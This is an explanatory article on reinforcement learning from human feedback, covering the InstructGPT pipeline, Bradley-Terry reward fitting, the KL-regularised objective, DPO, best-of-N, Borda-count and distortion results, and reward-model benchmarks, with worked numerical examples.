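# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what experiments have established and what theory explains

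## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what does its standard theory assume?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. It comes late in training, after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict how a text continues. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF helps turn that model into an assistant. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot write down as a rule or check with a program, but that people recognise when they compare two answers.

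Paul Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 to train agents to play Atari games, and other researchers soon applied it to summarising text. It became widely known at the end of 2022 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the form of RLHF that most later work starts from. The OpenAI team used GPT-3, a family of pretrained models with up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

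Their pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Further training starts from the resulting model, and a fixed copy of it serves as the *reference model*, which the final model should stay close to.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number. They kept it at six billion parameters even for the largest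 InstructGPT, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

The last step needed no new human labels. The language model being trained is now called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole answer to a prompt. The policy generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each one. The researchers subtracted from each score a penalty for departing from the reference model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

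Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Part of these gains came from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. InstructGPT's win rate against the supervised model alone, 73.4 ± 2%, is a better measure of what preference training added. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had. Scores fell on some public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the last stage of training.

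Preference training has since become one stage among several. Lambert, writing in September 2026, divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where an automatic check such as a unit test replaces the learned reward model. The proportions vary a great deal. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in late 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had large-scale training on verifiable rewards near the start, and a final stage that used preference reward models and more reasoning problems to refine the model. Several recipes of 2026 train separate specialist models, then distil them into one. Companies do not publish full details of how they train their leading models,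 so controlled evidence about RLHF comes largely from smaller models.

### From comparisons to a reward

A ranking tells us which answer a person preferred and nothing about by how much. To get numbers out of choices, the standard theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes directly, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

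$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2.

Fitting a reward model $r_\phi$ then amounts to logistic regression. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Training minimises

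$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

the average of the negative log-probability that the fitted model assigns to the choices people made. A pair costs 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 3 has no meaning in isolation, and the comparisons alone do not determine whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero.

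The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. As a rough illustration, suppose that every pair of answers had the same reward difference and that each contractor chose independently according to the formula. An agreement rate of 73% would then mean that each contractor picked the higher-reward answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. The difference surely varies between real pairs, but the calculation shows how the model treats all disagreement as noise around one shared reward.

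### The objective and its exact solution

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that people would find if they looked. Policy training maximises it, minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

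The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety and prevents collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

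Unusually for reinforcement learning, this problem has a solution that one can write down. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever total makes the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see that this is the optimum, put the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the objective becomes

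$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best answer starts out as the least likely.

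| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Answer with reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer with reward 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Expected reward | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

For β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.79, gives the β = 1 column. Halving β squares the exponential factors, which sharpens the distribution.

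The middle answer loses probability in both columns, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.7. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$ (1.03 and 1.31 here). If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the formula keeps it at zero, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens. PPO therefore never uses the formula. It samples answers and updates the policy in small steps to increase the objective. The formula describes the policy PPO would reach if it fully maximized the objective.

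### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the closed form without computing $Z$. Take the logarithm of the optimum and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels as soon as one substitutes this expression into the preference probability. What remains is a loss in the policy itself:

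$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the separate network's score. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the log probability ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by $\log Z$.

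DPO differs greatly from PPO in practice. In its basic form, DPO is *offline*, meaning it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy. PPO is *online* because it scores new answers from the policy as the policy changes. In the idealised theory, both methods should still reach the same policy.

### Best-of-N

A third way to use a reward model, called best-of-N, does not change the language model. It draws N answers from the reference model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers like it for experiments because N alone controls how hard they optimise.

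The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference model has a standard formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The derivation uses each answer's reward percentile $u$, between 0 and 1, among all possible answers. This percentile is uniformly distributed for one random answer and has density $N u^{N-1}$ for the best of N. Averaging $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under the best-of-N density gives the formula. The divergence grows slowly with N, from 0.64 nats for N = 4 to 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

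The formula is an upper bound on the KL, although many papers state it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route. The percentile argument treats answers as a continuum, in which the same answer never turns up twice. If no answer has probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so for N = 16 it stays below 0.01 nats when no answer is more likely than about 1 in 48,000. Long free-form answers should easily meet this condition, but short answers may not. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.47, but the formula gives 1.84, which is more than the 1.61 of a policy that always gives the best answer.

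Best-of-N is also close to optimal here. Best-of-4 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, so its expected reward is 1.53 at a KL of 0.56. The highest expected reward possible at that KL is about 1.55.

### Four assumptions

This algebra is correct, but it describes an actual training run only if four assumptions hold. Most disputes about RLHF are about which of them fail, and how badly.

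The standard theory assumes that each answer has a single true reward, shared by all raters, and that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. This rules out stable differences in taste between people, as well as circular preferences. Theorists often adopt this assumption while doubting it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but say in a footnote that it is not reasonable for data pooled across raters.

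The standard theory assumes that the reward model is accurate on whatever answers the policy learns to give. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the supervised models, but optimisation moves the policy towards answers that those models rarely gave, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Coverage* is how well the data include the kinds of answer that a good policy would give. Where coverage is poor, the proxy reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this extrapolation and the reduction of pairwise choices to single scores as the two approximations of standard RLHF.

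The standard theory assumes that the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. The closed form allows all possible distributions, but a network of a given architecture can express only some of them. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a small constructed example where this matters. The policy class is so restricted that DPO can express only a constant reward, so it returns the reference model unchanged. A separate reward model from a richer class learns that two answers have a reward of 2 and the third has a reward of 0, and the policy trained on it gives the third answer almost no probability as β shrinks. The example is artificial and does not show how often large networks are limited in this way.

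The standard theory assumes that the optimiser reaches the optimum. Real runs take a finite number of steps with noisy gradient estimates, and developers stop them when the budget runs out or the evaluations look best. Two algorithms with the same optimum can therefore produce quite different policies by the time training stops.

Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF with a separate reward model and DPO produce the same policy under three assumptions: optimisation is exact, the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, and the policies considered include the best one. This holds regardless of coverage and the number of comparisons. So when the two methods give different models in practice, at least one of these assumptions has failed, though the theorem does not identify which.

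### What an explanation has to do

Because of that gap, a theorem alone explains little about RLHF. An account explains a finding if it derives the finding from assumptions that hold in the runs where people observed it, and predicts something that rival accounts do not. A curve fitted to measurements can be very useful for planning the next run without meeting either condition. A proof may fail the first condition if it assumes unlimited data or a policy that can take any form. An intuitive story usually fails the second, because several such stories tend to fit the same result.

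The experiments of Swamy and colleagues show what meeting this standard involves. They asked why online training so often beats offline training when the two are equivalent under their own theorem. To keep differences between algorithms out of the comparison, they trained both with the DPO loss, using the same data and the same starting model. They then looked for evidence against each candidate explanation in turn. They favour the hypothesis that judging answers is simpler to learn than producing them, which they describe as the one they found the least evidence against. That claim is modest, but it is stronger than most of the explanations the field has for its other regularities.

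## Why do reward models work when people do not choose as the preference model assumes?

Raters disagree partly because they don't share a single reward, yet reward models fitted as if all disagreement were noise have produced policies that people clearly prefer. One reason is that the fitted model still ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, which is useful even when the assumption is false. That ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by how much people benefit.

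### How people choose

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but that rate alone can't show whether disagreements came from mistakes or from different preferences. The rate would be the same if all raters shared one reward and erred 16% of the time, or if 84% of them always picked one answer and 16% always picked the other without anyone making a mistake. Researchers need repeated choices from the same people, or a record of what differed between raters, to tell these cases apart.

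Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied and momentary errors. They looked for it in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. Their method fits a distribution of scores to each answer, then computes the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. That share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. A second version of the method gave lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the absolute values mean little, but both versions gave the lowest share on the combined data.

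A single ordering also fits poorly with human choices that have nothing to do with chatbots. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry orderings to those decisions. The fit used the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings, whereas a population that shared one ordering would need only one.

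Raters' choices also depend on what they believe about the system they are judging. For example, a rater might compare two partial car journeys, one along a cliff edge and one on a longer, safer road. The cliff route is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it doesn't. In a human study, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities produced statistically significant changes in their preferences. The standard preference model does not include these beliefs. The study did not use answers from language models, so the size of this effect in chatbot training is unknown.

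Circular choices, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would be an even more basic violation, because no assignment of scores can produce them. The evidence for them in people comes largely from psychology. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Amos Tversky's 1969 work but does not measure how often people's judgements of language-model answers form cycles. It does show that Bradley-Terry reward models do no better than random guessing on a cyclic data set created for the paper. The paper's alternative model gives each answer a vector and computes a preference from the angle between two vectors, so three answers spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next. This model predicted the cyclic choices almost perfectly. It also beat Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, though a more flexible model could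 score higher there for reasons unrelated to cycles.

### How language models choose

Some developers use a language model as the rater, and the evidence of circular choices is much more direct for these raters. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to choose between items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom to sacrifice to a runaway car, which American city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

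If choices come from comparing two fixed scores with independent noise, they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than such noise would allow, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

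Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several internally consistent orderings, much as a population of voters does. This explanation looks incomplete. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had effectively one component, so mixing cannot explain the violations there. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took the equivalent of nearly five orderings, and conflicting values are unlikely to be the cause because those comparisons have correct answers. These results concern language models and do not show that human raters choose in cycles.

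### What the fitted reward means

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to people's choices, the scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, however people make those choices. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Write $p(y \succ y')$ for the observed rate at which $y$ beats $y'$, and count an answer compared with itself as a half. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

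$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} p(y \succ y').$$

The right side is the answer's Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. This holds however raters choose, provided that comparisons are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the model can give any answer any score.

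This also explains Zhang and colleagues' result on cyclic data. In a symmetrical cycle of three answers, each wins as often as the others, so the reward model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair.

A two-answer example shows most simply how the Borda count can go wrong. Suppose that 60% of raters get a utility of 3 from answer A and 0 from B, while 40% get 10 from B and 0 from A. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. The majority picks A with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$ and the minority almost never does, so A wins 0.6 × 0.953, or about 57%, of all comparisons. The fitted reward favours A by $\log(0.57/0.43)$, about 0.29, although B's average utility is higher by 2.2 (4 against 1.8).

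Training on this reward lowers average utility. A reference model that gives each answer half the time has an average utility of 2.90. The optimal policy for the fitted reward has an average utility of 2.74 when the weight of the KL penalty, β, is 1, and 1.92 when β is 0.1. The optimal policy would reach 3.78 at β = 1 if the reward were the true average utilities.

More data would not help, because the strength of the minority's preference barely affects the comparisons:

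| Minority's gain from B | A's win rate | Fitted reward, A minus B | Average utility, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 57.2% | 0.29 | −2.2 |
| 100 | 57.2% | 0.29 | −38.2 |

A rater who already picks B nearly every time cannot pick it any more often, even if their preference for it grows stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm that sees only unlabelled pairwise choices can always recover the order of average utilities. Richer data may help. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of rater in a population requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. InstructGPT's contractors produced such rankings, but the standard loss splits them into pairs and ignores which pairs came from the same ranking.

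Under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order by average utility if hidden context adds noise to the answers' utilities that is independent and identically distributed across answers. Ordinary carelessness probably produces noise close to this, but a minority with strong interests in one kind of answer does not.

The order also depends on which answers the raters saw. If pairs are not sampled uniformly, an answer's score reflects how it did against the answers it was usually compared with. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, calculated this effect for a simulated robot that pushes a cube. They drew the candidate outcomes mostly from the predictions of the model being trained, much as RLHF pipelines do with answers. The best-fitting order then differed from the plain Borda count's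 order in 107 of 153 conditions. The task is very different from chat, but the same could happen with text because the calculation depends only on the distribution of outcomes, the choice of pairs and the judge's rule.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the lost utility with a ratio. It is the highest average utility that any policy could reach within a given KL divergence of the reference model, divided by the average utility of the policy that a training method returns. A ratio of 1 means that no policy within that limit does better, and a ratio of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had. A method's *distortion* is its worst ratio over all populations of raters.

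In their setting each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The number $s$ (which they call β) says how sharply choices respond to utility. With one comparison per rater, and with many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

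even with unlimited raters. To prove it, they describe a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny benefit from each of the others. For the right size of minority, every pair splits 50–50. The comparisons are then coin tosses and reveal nothing, though the special answer is better on average by exactly this factor.

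Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that raters prefer, and fits no scores. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. If preferences form a symmetrical three-way cycle and there is no KL limit, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. The best possible policy is one of the permitted rivals, so raters must prefer the Nash policy to it at least half the time, which limits how far the Nash policy can fall behind in utility.

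RLHF has weaker guarantees than the Nash approach. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, and for large $s$ it is at least about $s$, which is twice the Nash value.

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF without a KL limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
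| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. The proof uses three answers, A, B and C. For example, let $s$ be 10, and suppose nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one rater in 1,000 values B at 1 and A and C at 0. The comparisons include C about 2,000 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both nearly always lose, but B loses slightly less often because a few raters prefer it. B therefore gets a higher score than A, although A's average utility is about 100 times as large. If the reference model almost never gives C, the KL limit rules C out, and RLHF chooses B over A because B has the higher score.

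This requires a large mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the reference model's answers. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from supervised models similar to its reference model, which should make such an extreme case unlikely. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF can still fail exponentially when the two distributions are identical.

Nash learning has a better worst case, but it does not recover information that the comparisons lack. In the example with gains of 3 and 10, it would also produce A every time without a KL limit, because A wins 57% of comparisons. Both methods then have a distortion of 4/1.8, or about 2.2.

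Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, recover some of the loss by using information about who is asking. Their method learns a policy that can give different groups different answers, and it matches the optimal bound for every group at once, even where the groups overlap. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. Both figures are low, which suggests that distortion in real populations can be far below the worst case, at least for coffee preferences.

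### When a well-estimated reward gives a bad policy

Training can fail for reasons other than differences in raters' tastes. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) finds that it can fail even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true.

They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. In a language model, these could be the activations just before the output layer. Fitting the weights to $n$ comparisons then gives an error of at most

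$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound. But this error has a particular definition. It gives each direction in feature space a weight according to how much the compared answers differed along it. If no comparison ever varied some feature, a mistake about that feature's weight counts for nothing.

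A policy that maximises the fitted reward will exploit such mistakes. If an answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win, the best fit gives it the highest score the model permits. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons $n$ above one. A *pessimistic* policy uses the lowest reward consistent with the data instead of the best estimate, so answers that the data hardly cover score low until there is evidence for them. On the same problem, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

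This guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the answers a good policy would give. The algorithm is also hard to apply directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty serves a similar purpose in practice. This similarity supports the usual reason for using the penalty, but the theorem covers only the pessimistic algorithm, so it does not prove that the penalty works as well.

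### Why the false assumption often does little harm

Hao Sun and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, even if its probabilities are wrong. For best-of-N this is exactly true, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. A logistic curve of the wrong shape therefore does no harm there, as long as the order is still correct.

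When training uses a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. In the earlier example of three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy for β = 1 gives the best answer 53% of the time. If the reward model scores the answers 0, 1 and 4, the order is the same but the optimal policy gives the best answer 89% of the time. Developers can correct an error in the overall scale of the rewards by changing β, but not an error in the relative sizes of the gaps.

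The argument about order also covers random mistakes. If raters flip each choice at random with probability ε, a Borda count of $b$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)b$, which preserves the order for any ε below one half. With 20% of labels flipped, the gaps between answers shrink to 60% of their size, and measuring them equally well takes roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many comparisons. So the main effect of random label noise is that more comparisons are needed. Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer, such as long ones, change the order, and collecting more comparisons does not remove them.

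An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows both the tolerance and its limits. They trained reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half and on both. They then measured how often each model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness, and how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which aim to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

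| Training data | Agreement on helpfulness | Harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

A model trained only on the harmlessness labels predicts which answer is more helpful no better than chance. Yet adding those labels to the helpfulness data lowered agreement on helpfulness by only 4.4 percentage points, so they did little damage on most prompts. Where the two criteria conflict, the single score is a compromise between the two groups of raters, and it favours the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Learning a distribution of scores for each answer, and ranking answers by the bottom 1% of that distribution, reduced this rate to 13.4%. This ranking penalises answers that one criterion rates very badly. Agreement on helpfulness with this method was 66.2%.

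Developers commonly evaluate RLHF by how often people prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, which probably also hides some of the harm. The Borda count is an average win rate, so a policy trained to raise it should do well on this test even when it lowers average utility. In the example with gains of 3 and 10, a policy that always gives A would beat one that always gives B in 57% of comparisons, so switching from B to A would count as an improvement. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised model is good evidence that most raters liked the change, but weaker evidence of how much anyone gained or lost.

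### Why one score works across unrelated prompts

These results leave out how reward models generalise to new prompts. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the model learns from a limited set of prompts, yet every working reward model gives useful scores on prompts it has never seen. The Borda theorem concerns a fixed set of answers, each with its own score. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and explicitly set aside generalisation to others. Zhu and colleagues cover many prompts, but they assume that one set of weights is correct for all of them.

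That assumption is strong. The linear reward model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe applies one vector of weights to the network's features (LLaMA 7B, for example, has 4,096). The same vector has to separate good limericks from bad ones and good tax advice from bad, which can work only if the network represents both differences partly along the same direction. It is not obvious why pretraining a network to predict text should produce such a direction.

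Only the reward differences between answers to the same prompt have to transfer, but they must have roughly the right sign and size on every prompt because the same β applies to all prompts.

Two explanations seem plausible. Pretrained networks may already represent something like general quality, so that a few tens of thousands of comparisons are enough to locate it. Or the reward model may rely on simple features that raters favour on nearly all prompts, such as length or a confident tone. Testing reward models on new kinds of prompt, with pairs of answers matched for those features, could distinguish the two explanations. A reward model that has learned to recognise general quality should still pick the better answer, whereas the accuracy of one that relies on the simple features should fall towards 50%.

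## Which properties of a reward model make the trained model better?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. High accuracy is a good indicator of best-of-N performance but a weak indicator of how good a policy will be after training. The result of training also depends on how far apart the scores are and how well the reward model scores the answers that the policy being trained tends to give.

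### What benchmark scores predict

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in both roles. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, which random scoring would do 25% of the time.

For best-of-N, the researchers drew 16 answers to each test question from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven public tests of skills including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

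The relationship was much looser for PPO. The researchers trained the same Tülu model against 17 reward models and kept the best checkpoint for each. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave policies about as good as the DPO version.

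Some reward models at the top of the benchmark barely improved the policy. Performance fell most when the reward model and the policy started from different models. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly with the Tülu policy, even though Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained base. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

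*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported signs of this. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters improved best-of-N results, but the policies trained with PPO improved surprisingly little overall.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, went further and claimed that moderately accurate reward models give the best policies. Their evidence for a general rule is weak. They trained T5 models, which are small by current standards, to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They scored the results with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%. The most accurate reward models used in training reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the scoring models were hardly better than the models whose effects they were measuring.

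A reward model's benchmark accuracy better predicts the trained model's performance when the benchmark resembles the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, also trained the supervised Tülu 3 8B against 17 reward models, and tested the policies on questions about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural questions explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained under 10%.

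### How an accurate reward model can slow training down

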